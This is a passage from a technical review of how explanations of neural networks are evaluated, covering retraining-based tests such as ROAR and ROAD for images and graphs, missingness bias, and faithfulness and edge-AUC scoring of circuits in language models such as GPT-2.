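AXE treats a feature that predicts the model's output as one that the model relies on. Suppose a lender's model uses postcode and ignores race, but the two are closely linked in the data. An explanation that names race would score almost as well as one that names postcode. AXE can also miss features that matter only in combination. If a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two balanced yes-or-no features is present, neither feature alone predicts the output, so at $n = 1$ AXE would score both at about 0.5.

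The scores also need a baseline. If a model predicts "no" for 90% of people, neighbours chosen on an irrelevant feature will mostly get "no" too, and a useless explanation will score around 0.9. AXE is open to the same argument that Rawal and colleagues make against PGI. A program could search for the features with the highest AXE score and present them as its explanation, which would guarantee it the top score.

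AXE is hard to apply to graphs because it compares inputs feature by feature. Patient records share features such as blood pressure, but the seventh bond in one molecule has no counterpart in another. Using AXE would first require describing each graph by shared features, such as its number of edges or whether it contains a house-shaped subgraph.

Even then, AXE could not show whether a network trained on BA-2Motifs counts edges or recognises houses, because both kinds of network give the same output for every graph in the dataset. An explanation that names the number of edges and one that names the house would both get perfect scores, for both networks. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, say that explanations should differ when models reach similar predictions by different mechanisms. But AXE's only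 information about a model is its outputs on the dataset, so it can detect a difference in mechanism only if some of those outputs differ. Altered graphs would separate these two networks, but AXE is designed to avoid such artificial inputs.

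## Correcting for inputs the model was never trained on

Deleting half of a molecule's bonds leaves loose atoms and fragments rather than a molecule. If the network's output changes, a fidelity score can't show whether it changed because the deleted bonds were important or because the input was too different from the training data.

*GInX-Eval* gives an example from mutagenicity data. When the researchers cut toxic molecules down to their explanations, the network's internal representations of the fragments resembled those of non-toxic molecules, and it classified them as non-toxic even though they were valid pieces of toxic molecules. A sufficiency test would give the explainer a lower score for this. On BA-2Motifs, random explanations got the best sufficiency score. On a set of handwritten digits converted to graphs, the reference explanation scored best when it was inverted, with the important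 edges marked unimportant and vice versa.

The error can also favour one prediction over others. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give the example of a network that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out patches elsewhere in the scan, the network classified it as "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. They found that blacking out patches generally pushed the network's predictions towards "healthy", and they call this kind of distortion missingness bias.

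Few evaluations of graph explanations account for inputs the model was never trained on. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, list 19 earlier works, 16 of which measure sufficiency. They judge that only two of those 16 account for such inputs.

### Retraining on the damaged images

If the trouble is that the network has never seen damaged inputs, one remedy is to train a network on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced this idea for images under the name ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

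1. Train a network, and use an explainer to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels, such as 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.

A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better explainer. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each setting and compared the explainers against random rankings and an edge-detection filter, neither of which uses the network.

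One network classified 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with grey cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images classified 63.5% of them correctly. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar grey pixels rather than from lost information.

The method was also tested on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. Features were removed in the order given by the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until the informative features began to be removed.

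On the photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient method) all did worse than random rankings. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both add noise to the image 15 times and compute an explanation each time. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared scores, while VarGrad takes the variance of the original scores. Hooker and colleagues couldn't explain why these two methods worked so well, but noticed that the methods tended to remove whole objects.

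### The hole gives the answer away

Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explainer marks the object, and ROAR paints over it in grey. A network retrained on these pictures can still get every one right by checking which side the grey patch is on. Accuracy doesn't fall, so ROAR gives the explainer a bad score.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that this happens with ordinary photographs. They trained a network on only the masks, without pixel values, for images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One explainer's masks were enough to reach almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the full images.

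They split the information that a damaged image $x'$ carries about the class $C$ into three terms, where $M$ is the mask and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x')$$

ROAR's result depends on the left-hand side of the equation. The first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, is the one worth measuring. The second term is what the mask reveals about the class. The third would offset the second, but it is zero if the mask can be inferred from the damaged image, and grey patches make the mask easy to spot.

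To hide the missing pixels, they replace each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. When adjacent pixels are missing, their averages depend on one another, so the software solves for all of them together.

This made the results much more consistent. Removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first ought to rank explainers similarly. With grey patches and retraining, the rank correlation between the two was −0.01, and with the blended pixels it was 0.61. Retraining also made little difference, since rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the order of removal. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining and called the resulting method ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating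 one explainer took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

Another advantage of ROAD is that it tests the original network. But agreement between two tests doesn't show that either is right, and all eight explainers in the comparison were versions of two methods. ROAD is also hard to transfer to graphs, because a missing pixel usually resembles its neighbours, but averaging the bonds around a missing bond doesn't give a sensible replacement.

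### Blurring an explanation improves its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another weakness in both ROAR and ROAD. They blurred the explanations before scoring them. The blurring used only the importance scores, not the image or the network, so it can't have added any information about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

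That result is less damaging than it sounds, because some of the blurred explanations may really have been better guides to what the network used. Pixel-by-pixel gradients are very noisy, and smoothing a noisy measurement often gives a better estimate even though, like blurring, it adds no information.

A test with random explanations raises an objection to ROAR that is harder to answer. On photographs of 200 bird species, Song and colleagues removed half of each image in two ways. A retrained network reached 71% accuracy when they removed scattered random pixels, but only 28% when they removed one random rectangle. Neither explanation depends on the network, yet ROAR scores the rectangle much better. Across explainers, smoother masks also went with better ROAR scores, and a straight line through the results accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may therefore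 score well partly because they remove solid regions.

Song and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of smoothness next to the score. They tested only images and leave open whether graphs have a similar bias.

### Retraining graph networks

Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024) adapted retraining to graphs in *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*. They trained one new network on only the edges that an explainer ranked highest, and another on only the edges it ranked lowest. If the explainer is good, the first network should have high accuracy and the second low accuracy. Unlike Hooker and colleagues, they tested both networks on the original graphs, partly because removing edges can create new patterns that reveal the class.

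If the new network classifies whole graphs well, the edges it trained on must have been informative. Poor performance doesn't show that the edges were uninformative, because the training may have failed for some other reason.

Removing edges can leave isolated nodes behind, and the researchers found that these matter. With almost no edges left, networks still reached 65% accuracy on one dataset and 85% on another, because they could classify graphs by the types of atom or other node present. Deleting the isolated nodes lowered these figures to 17% and 65%. (The paper assigns the first pair to MUTAG and the second to ENZYME, which has six classes. It probably has them the wrong way round, since 17% is what guessing gets with six classes, and always choosing the larger class gets 66% on MUTAG.)

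In most of Rezaei and colleagues' experiments, GNNExplainer did about as well as random scores. PGExplainer did well on BA-2Motifs with a graph convolutional network, but no better than random when they added a third class of graphs with triangles. On BA-2Motifs, networks trained on Grad-CAM's top edges and on its bottom edges both did well, because Grad-CAM had marked only one of the two motifs and either motif is enough to separate the classes. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that retraining can't serve as a general benchmark, and recommend it for comparing explainers on a particular network, dataset and explanation size.

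*GInX-Eval* fine-tunes the original network instead of starting again from random weights. At each removal level $t$, from 10% upwards, it removes that share of the top-ranked edges from all graphs, continues training the network on the damaged training graphs, and measures the accuracy on the damaged test graphs. Its main score is the error rate:

$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{accuracy after removing the top } t$$

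A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explainers whose top edges do the most damage:

$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\,\ldots,\,0.8} (1-t)\,\big[\text{GInX}(t+0.1) - \text{GInX}(t)\big]$$

Suppose removing edges raises the error rate by 0.4 in total. EdgeRank is 0.4 if the whole rise happens as the first 10% of edges are removed, and 0.08 if it happens as the share removed goes from 80% to 90%.

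The researchers tested the procedure on artificial graphs that contain either a house or a grid. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell whether they first removed the reference explanation, the edges outside it, or random edges. With fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply at 10% removal when they removed the reference explanation first, but removing the other edges first did not reduce it. This also shows that the edges labelled as the explanation carry information the network can't easily get elsewhere.

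They then report that Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, PGExplainer and two other methods removed edges that were less informative than randomly selected ones, while GNNExplainer was among the best methods. This seems to contradict Rezaei and colleagues, who found GNNExplainer close to random and Grad-CAM relatively stable.

The two studies may agree more than they appear to. On every dataset except the benzene one, random removal did about as much damage as removing the reference explanation. *GInX-Eval* describes GNNExplainer as competitive with both, so it also found GNNExplainer close to random, but on a test where random explanations do well.

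Random removal may do so much damage because it usually breaks the ring. A BA-2Motifs graph with a ring has 25 edges, five of them in the ring, so removing seven edges at random breaks the ring 84% of the time. An explainer that concentrated on the wrong part of the graph would leave the ring intact and score much worse than random. A method that scores worse than random here may therefore have found a compact but uninformative region, or one that the network used but could do without after fine-tuning.

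### A retrained network is a different network

A peer reviewer of the ROAR paper raised the central objection in the published reviews (NeurIPS, 2019). People use an explainer to find out how their existing model makes decisions, but ROAR trains new models, so it doesn't test whether the explanation is faithful to the original one. The reviewer asked whether ROAR would penalise an explainer for correctly revealing that a model relies only on telltale pixels in the corner of an image.

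Suppose a network recognises dogs mainly by a watermark that appears on most of the dog photographs, so an explainer that marks the watermark is right. If researchers remove the watermark and hide the gap, a new network trained on the altered photographs can learn to recognise the dogs themselves, and accuracy hardly falls. Removing the dogs' faces lowers accuracy more, so an explainer that wrongly marks the faces probably gets the better score.

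Something similar can happen with a network that classifies BA-2Motifs graphs by counting edges. If every graph in the new training set keeps exactly eight edges, the edge count no longer distinguishes the classes, and the new network has to learn something else, possibly the motifs. If it does learn the motifs, an explainer that marks them will score well even though the original network never used them.

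Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated model is not the one the explainer explained. They reply that the score still means something when one considers what could have caused it:

- If accuracy falls, especially compared with random removal, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network.
- If accuracy holds up, either the network didn't use those pixels or the image contains the same information elsewhere. Redundancy of the second kind should show up as a sudden drop once enough pixels are gone.

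The first half of this reply is reasonable for a network that has learned most of what it can from its data. The two networks also share a design and a task, so they will often learn similar things. The second half is weaker because a sudden drop can show that two sets of pixels carried the same information, but not which set the original network used, and the explainer was supposed to identify that set.

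An experiment by Rezaei and colleagues supports the objection. They took Grad-CAM's explanations of a GIN trained on BA-2Motifs and used them to train both a new GIN and a graph convolutional network. With 30% of the edges kept, the two networks' accuracies differed widely. Since both learned from the same explanations, the difference came from the networks themselves.

Fine-tuning only partly answers the objection. The network starts from its original weights and may keep much of what it learned, but if it relied on a watermark to identify dogs, it can still learn to recognise them by other features once the watermark is gone.

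These scores are better suited to finding which inputs carry information about the label than which inputs a particular network uses. A biologist searching for the part of a molecule that kills bacteria may care more about the former. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (February 2026) makes this its explicit goal. Its premise is that a real cause still has its effect when circumstances change, so a network trained to rely on good explanations should perform better on unfamiliar data.

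To score an explainer, the researchers first reduce its explanations to one representative pattern. They then train a new network with a penalty for responding to nodes outside that pattern, and test it on graphs unlike the training set, such as heavier molecules. The score is the percentage improvement over a network trained without the penalty:

$$\text{EGS} = \frac{P_{\text{guided}} - P_{\text{plain}}}{P_{\text{plain}}} \times 100\%$$

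Here $P$ is accuracy on the unfamiliar graphs, with each class counting equally. If guidance raises it from 0.80 to 0.84, the score is 5%.

The researchers trained 11,200 networks on two artificial and two molecular datasets. Networks that use attention improved by 0.01% to 10.58% in the main results when guided by reference explanations. Guidance from the eight explainers mostly improved results on the mutagenicity data, but by much less than the reference explanations did.

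The scores are somewhat inflated because each dataset has four groups, which allow three pairings of training and test groups, and each score is the best of the three. If guidance had no effect and each pairing were equally likely to go up or down, the best of three would still be positive seven times out of eight.

Many explainers scored exactly zero on the triangle dataset because their representative pattern had shrunk to a path of three nodes. Such a path matches almost anywhere in a graph, so no nodes were left to penalise. Even reference explanations sometimes made things worse, as they did for GIN on some groups of molecules in the fluoride–carbonyl dataset.

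This score isn't designed to measure faithfulness, and a faithful explanation can lower it. If a network relies on an accidental pattern in its training data, an explainer that reveals this will guide the new network towards the same pattern, which fails when the data change.

### Removing less, and leaving the network alone

An auditor who needs to know what a particular network relies on can't replace it with another, but can make the altered inputs more like the ones the network was trained on.

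Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, remove only a random part of what an ordinary fidelity test would remove, and average over many random draws:

$$\text{Fid}^+_{\alpha} = f_c(G) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_c(G \setminus R_\alpha(S))\big]$$

$$\text{Fid}^-_{\beta} = f_c(G) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_c(S \cup R_\beta(G \setminus S))\big]$$

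Here $R_\alpha(S)$ is a random selection that includes each edge of the marked part $S$ with probability $\alpha$, and $R_\beta$ includes each unmarked edge with probability $\beta$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0 gives the usual scores.

Suppose an explainer marks six of a molecule's 30 bonds. The usual sufficiency test deletes the other 24. With $\beta$ at 0.9, the new version deletes an average of 2.4 of those 24, so the input stays much closer to the original molecule. Zheng and colleagues report that the new scores agree better with reference explanations than the usual scores do.

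The scores now measure how sensitive the network is to slight damage, which often leaves the output unchanged when evidence is redundant. In the A-or-B model, removing both inputs lowers the output by 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, both are removed in only about 1 in 100 draws, so the average drop is 0.01, even though the explanation marked the only inputs that matter.

In a follow-up, *F-Fidelity* (2025), Zheng and colleagues combine partial removal with fine-tuning. They fine-tune the network once, on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, and then delete a limited random portion of the elements the explainer marked. The explainer has no influence on the fine-tuning, so its masks can't leak the class to the network. The fine-tuned network is still not quite the original, but it is the same for every explainer. To test the score, the researchers made deliberately worse versions of good explainers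 and checked whether the score put them in the right order. It did so better than earlier measures.

*NICE* changes what removing an edge does inside the network. Most graph explainers use masks that weaken an edge by shrinking its messages. If an edge carries 10% of the total squared size of a layer's messages, removing it reduces that total by at least 10%, and the shrinkage builds up from layer to layer. The researchers call this scale drift. It occurred even when they used reference explanations as the masks, so bad explanations can't be the whole cause.

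They replace the lost part of a message with noise:

$$\tilde{m} = \sqrt{\rho}\, m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\varepsilon$$

The original message is $m$, and $\varepsilon$ is a vector of the same length in a random direction. The message is intact when $\rho$ is 1 and pure noise when $\rho$ is 0. Its expected squared length is the same for every $\rho$, so a change in the output can't come from shrinking messages.

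However, a random message isn't the same as a missing one. It may push the network towards a wrong answer, and it may contain values that the network never produces, such as negative numbers in a layer whose messages are always positive. NICE also generates explanations rather than scoring those from other methods. Its AUC was on average 7.57% higher than the best rival's across eight benchmarks, but that result reflects the whole method, including its other new components, and relies on the benchmarks' labels.

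Sridhar and colleagues correct the network's output without changing the network or the way parts of the input are removed. Their method, MCal, replaces the network's raw class scores $z$ for a damaged input with $Wz + b$. It learns $W$ and $b$ by making the corrected prediction match the network's own prediction for the undamaged input. With two classes, it learns only six numbers, so it needs far less computation than retraining. It also works on models whose weights are inaccessible. The bias grows with the amount removed, so the researchers recommend a separate correction for each level of removal.

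In tests on medical images, text and tables, MCal reduced missingness bias about as well as methods that need more computation, and sometimes better. It can correct a general bias towards predicting "healthy", but it applies the same formula to every input with the same amount removed. Two scans with the same amount removed and the same raw scores therefore get the same correction, even if one has lost the tumour and the other only background.

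The researchers also report that LIME and SHAP explanations of brain scans got better sufficiency scores after the correction. This is weak evidence that the explanations improved, because MCal learns to recover the original prediction from a damaged input, and sufficiency measures how closely the prediction on a damaged input matches the original. If they computed sufficiency on the corrected model, as seems likely, the score could have improved without any change in how the explainers ranked the pixels.

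## Scoring circuits inside language models

The explanations discussed so far mark parts of a model's input. Researchers who study language models often want to know which parts of the model itself produce a behaviour. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, is a graph of components that pass signals to one another. An explanation can therefore be a set of connections between components, called a circuit. Researchers score circuits in much the same ways as explanations of inputs, and run into many of the same problems.

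### One behaviour in GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how a small language model, GPT-2 small, completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Mary and John have gone to a store and the text ends with "John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gives every possible next word a logit, and a higher logit means a more probable word. The indirect object's logit was higher than the subject's in 99.3% of the paper's sentences, by 3.56 on average.

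GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. The researchers traced the behaviour to 26 of them. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit also includes heads that make the right answer less likely, and backup heads that copy the name only when the usual ones are disabled.

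"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its 26-head circuit by fixing every other head at its average output on sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference was still 87% of the full model's. This is a sufficiency test like those for input explanations, and redundancy is a problem here too. Knocking out all the main name-copying heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. A smaller circuit without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the answer came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was 0.46 away.

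A circuit can therefore have a good sufficiency score and still be incomplete. To test for completeness, Wang and colleagues also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two did behave alike when random sets of heads were removed, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left them 3.09 apart, nearly the whole effect. The best-known circuit in a language model is incomplete by this test.

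### ACDC and the edge classifier

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. An edge in their graph carries one component's output to a later component. ACDC works as follows:

1. Run the model on corrupted prompts, such as sentences with three unrelated names, and store every signal.
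2. Run it on the normal prompts. Starting at the output and working backwards, replace each edge's signal with the stored one.
3. If this moves the output distribution further from the original by less than a threshold, remove the edge for good. Otherwise keep it.

To grade the result, they treated circuit discovery as binary classification of edges. Circuits that other researchers had found by hand supplied the labels. For the indirect-object task, 1,041 of roughly 33,000 edges counted as positive. Each threshold gives one circuit and so one point on a ROC curve, and the area under the curve is the score. (A looser threshold doesn't always keep every edge that a stricter one keeps, so this AUC describes a family of circuits rather than a single ranking.)

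"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" compares ACDC with Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask much as GNNExplainer does, and with a method that uses gradients to rank components. The table gives edge AUCs for the indirect-object task and for Greater-Than, in which the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year.

| Task | Quantity the search preserves | Replacement signal | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | Gradient ranking |
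|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Output distribution | Corrupted prompt | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Indirect object | Logit difference | Corrupted prompt | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Indirect object | Output distribution | Zero | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Greater-Than | Output distribution | Corrupted prompt | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-Than | Probability difference | Corrupted prompt | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
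| Greater-Than | Output distribution | Zero | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |

Each method ranks first in at least one row. ACDC ranks first on both tasks with the settings its inventors recommend, but it can score below chance with other settings.

*PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster version of ACDC and still uses edge AUC to assess its faithfulness. It reports an edge AUC of 0.98 for ordinary ACDC on the indirect-object task, well above the 0.869 in the original ACDC paper. GNNExplainer's scores also varied between papers.

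### What the hand-found labels contain

Conmy and colleagues labelled the 1,041 edges in groups rather than establishing each one individually. They took the connections that Wang and colleagues had described between groups of heads, and linked every head in one group to every head in the next. They also added all the connections between these heads and the MLPs, the model's other main type of component, which the original study had left largely unexamined. For Greater-Than, a full list of the published connections would have more than doubled the reference, so they used a shorter one.

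A reference circuit can fail at the task it is meant to explain. In a third task, a small model fills in the documentation of a Python function by naming its next argument. The 37-edge reference circuit, run by itself, gives a wrong argument a higher logit than the correct one on average. Its average logit difference is −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model. ACDC found a 258-edge circuit that reached 0.58. At least 221 of those edges count as false positives when compared with the reference, even though only the ACDC circuit does the task.

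Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the reference circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and lack important ones. With a low threshold, ACDC also found heads that the indirect-object study had not reported. Scoring against the reference circuit counts these heads as errors, whether or not they contribute to the behaviour.

Published descriptions of what each component does can be unreliable too. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent that explains circuits. They examined an attention head that earlier work had described as attending to the previous word, and found that in 150 ordinary texts, the previous word got the most attention in only 42% of cases. The language model behind the agent also seemed to have memorised at least one of the published circuits, so the agent could match the reference without learning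 anything from its experiments.

### High overlap, no behaviour

Imperfect labels might still be useful if circuits that match them also reproduce the behaviour. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, tested this on GPT-2 small. They measured faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is a measure of task performance such as the logit difference, $N$ is the full network, $C$ is the circuit with every other edge carrying its signal from a corrupted prompt, and $\emptyset$ is the network with all edges replaced in this way. On the indirect-object task, $m(N)$ was 3.80 and $m(\emptyset)$ was 0.03, so a circuit with a logit difference of 1.9 is about 50% faithful.

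Edge attribution patching (EAP) finds circuits by using gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each edge. On the indirect-object task, the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the circuit found by hand was 0% faithful. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than was 51% faithful.

A circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still fail if it lacks a crucial connection. On a task where the model chooses between singular and plural verbs, EAP missed the edge from the input words to the first MLP, and its circuits reproduced none of the behaviour until they had about 1,000 edges. Such a mistake barely changes an edge classification score, because every edge has the same weight. With 1,041 labelled edges, a ranking that puts one of them last but is otherwise perfect still has an AUC of 0.999.

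The 90% figure is lenient because it counts components rather than edges and ignores components that were wrongly included. Overlap still has some use. Across pairs of tasks, the overlap between two circuits' components correlated at 0.86 with one circuit's faithfulness on the other's task. But intermediate overlaps were hard to interpret. The circuit for naming a word's category and the circuit for naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit was 61% faithful on the country task, but the country circuit was only 20% faithful on the category task.

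Hanna and colleagues also improved the search with EAP-IG, a variant of EAP that averages the gradients over several blends of the normal and corrupted prompts. Its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six main tasks.

### Training a model around a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, replaced hand-found labels with 86 small transformers built to contain known circuits. Most began as programs that a tool called Tracr had compiled into transformer weights. Compiled transformers have known circuits, but most of their weights are zero, unlike those of an ordinary model. The researchers therefore trained new transformers to follow the same circuits, under three requirements:

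- The model gives the right answer.
- If a circuit component receives the signal it would have had on another input, the output changes as it would in the compiled model.
- If a component outside the circuit receives such a signal, the output stays the same.

The third requirement was their addition to an existing training method. Without it, components outside the intended circuit still influenced the output.

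On 16 of these models, ACDC clearly beat the version of Subnetwork Probing that masks whole components. Earlier comparisons on a handful of tasks had not shown a clear difference between the two. EAP with integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC. Plain EAP did poorly, perhaps partly because it depends on gradients and training had left the models with very small ones.

Even these circuits are known only for one kind of replacement, in which signals are taken from another input. When the researchers set signals to zero instead, some components outside the circuit affected the output. The third requirement allows this, because such a component can supply a constant that the rest of the model relies on. The models are also tiny and perform one task each. Gupta and colleagues present the benchmark as a minimum standard because they think a method that fails on it won't give faithful results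 on large language models. As with the hand-built graph networks, passing is weaker evidence about a method than failing is.

### Faithfulness at every circuit size

Nobody has a known circuit for a large pretrained model, so Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, score circuits there by behaviour. Their benchmark covers four tasks and models of up to 8 billion parameters. To avoid picking one circuit size, they compute the faithfulness $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarise the curve with two areas:

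$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit with a fraction $k$ of the edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best.

CPR and CMD can rank methods differently because $f$ can exceed 1. A circuit that leaves out the heads that make "Mary" less likely may favor "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. For example, two methods might be compared at just three circuit sizes, with none, half and all of the edges. If one method's circuits have faithfulness 0, 1 and 1, joining the points with straight lines gives a CPR of 0.75 and a CMD of 0.25. If the other's have 0, 1.4 and 1, its CPR is 0.95 and its CMD, calculated from the same three points, is 0.45. The second method therefore scores better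 on CPR but worse on CMD. Mueller and colleagues suggest CPR for finding the parts that help with a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including what hurts its performance.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) adopts both measures, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD for Llama 3.1. But *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that CMD can penalise a method for correctly identifying components that work against the right answer, even though the measure was meant to reward this. Including these components in a circuit lowers $f$, which worsens CMD.

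The integrals also give small circuits little weight. Circuits with at most 5% of the edges cover only 5% of the range of sizes, while those with 20% or more cover 80% of it. The labelled indirect-object circuit has about 3% of the edges. Two methods could perform very differently on circuits that small, the ones a person might be able to read, and still get almost the same CPR.

Nobody knows the best attainable CPR or CMD for a real model. Partly for this reason, Mueller and colleagues also trained a model with a known indirect-object circuit, in the style of InterpBench, and returned to scoring by AUC over edges for that model.

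### When the more faithful circuit behaves worse

Area measures are useful only if a more faithful circuit is a better one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured each circuit's faithfulness as the negative KL divergence between the full model's output distribution and the circuit's, on 100 prompts. Its behaviour score was the share of answers that matched the full model's on 100 other prompts. For Greater-Than, the behaviour score was the share of predicted years that were late enough. They called a pair misranked when the more faithful circuit had the lower behaviour score.

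They ran four search methods 30 times each on four tasks with pretrained models. One was Edge-SP, a version of Subnetwork Probing that masks edges. The table shows the share of pairs of circuits from the same method that faithfulness misranked. The figures in brackets are the average loss in behaviour, in percentage points. In the faithfulness test, the edges outside the circuit carried signals from another prompt (resampling), average signals or zeros, depending on the column.

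| Search method | Resampled | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

A coin toss would misrank about half the pairs, so faithfulness with resampled signals is informative but unreliable. The losses in that column are small. On the indirect-object task, each circuit was tested on 100 held-out prompts with three sets of replacement signals, so one percentage point is three of 300 runs. Noise probably caused some of the misrankings, where two circuits were almost equally good. That may be why EAP-IG has the highest misranking rate, since its circuits averaged 98% on the indirect-object task and nearly 100% on Greater-Than.

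Failures were larger when the researchers made the circuits themselves by swapping some edges of a reference circuit for others. On Greater-Than, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs when it used resampled signals and 53.4% when it used zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the circuit that faithfulness ranked higher was 26 points worse on average. But when the researchers compared the reference indirect-object circuit with edited versions of it, faithfulness misranked only 3.9% of pairs with zeros, compared with 33.9% with average signals.

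Geng and colleagues attribute such misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still receive signals from outside it, and replacing those signals makes them compute under unfamiliar conditions, much as deleting bonds from a molecule gives a graph network an input unlike those it was trained on. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that were still misranked on new prompts and restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact model, leaving both circuits unchanged. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough to correct it.

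The search had up to 50 attempts per case, though, and some attempts restored 80% of the groups. A success also had to hold on held-out prompts, which rules out simple overfitting. Knowing how many correct rankings the same search could overturn would also help in judging the 96. The researchers warn that a restored signal may supply information the circuit would never have computed.

### The yardstick is another stand-in

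The behaviour score always used resampled signals, even when the faithfulness score used zeros. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% therefore shows that zeros and resampling give different results. Concluding that the zeros are wrong requires assuming that resampling is right.

One reason to trust resampling more than replacing a component's signal with zero is that resampled signals occur in the model on some input. But resampling can't detect a component whose signal is the same on every prompt. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, a circuit-finding method, on two compiled transformers with known circuits. It recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros (an AUC of 1), but scored only 0.68 and 0.20 with signals from other prompts. Zero is a normal value in compiled transformers, so this result may not carry over to trained ones, but it does show that neither replacement is right for every model.

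Even when both scores use resampling, they can disagree because one tracks probabilities and the other tracks only the top answer. The two versions of fidelity can disagree for the same reason. Which circuit is worse depends on whether the probabilities matter to the person using the explanation.

Other circuits can also get a higher behaviour score than a known mechanism. Across ten InterpBench models, the circuits found by EAP-IG scored higher on average than the known circuit on nine and tied on one. On one of the nine, they averaged 100%, compared with 97.8% for the known circuit. Geng and colleagues accept that matching the model's answers doesn't establish that a circuit is the actual mechanism. They claim only that faithfulness misranks circuits by how well they reproduce the model's behaviour.

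### Thirty runs, thirty circuits

The same experiment shows how much a discovered circuit can vary between runs. Each of the 30 runs searched with its own random seed and 100 prompts. The table gives the average behaviour score, with the number of different circuits among the 30 runs in brackets. Every circuit is the same size as the reference circuit for its task.

| Task | Reference | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-SP |
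|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, 963 edges | 99.0% | 90.5% (30) | 98.1% (30) | 94.7% (30) | 85.6% (30) |
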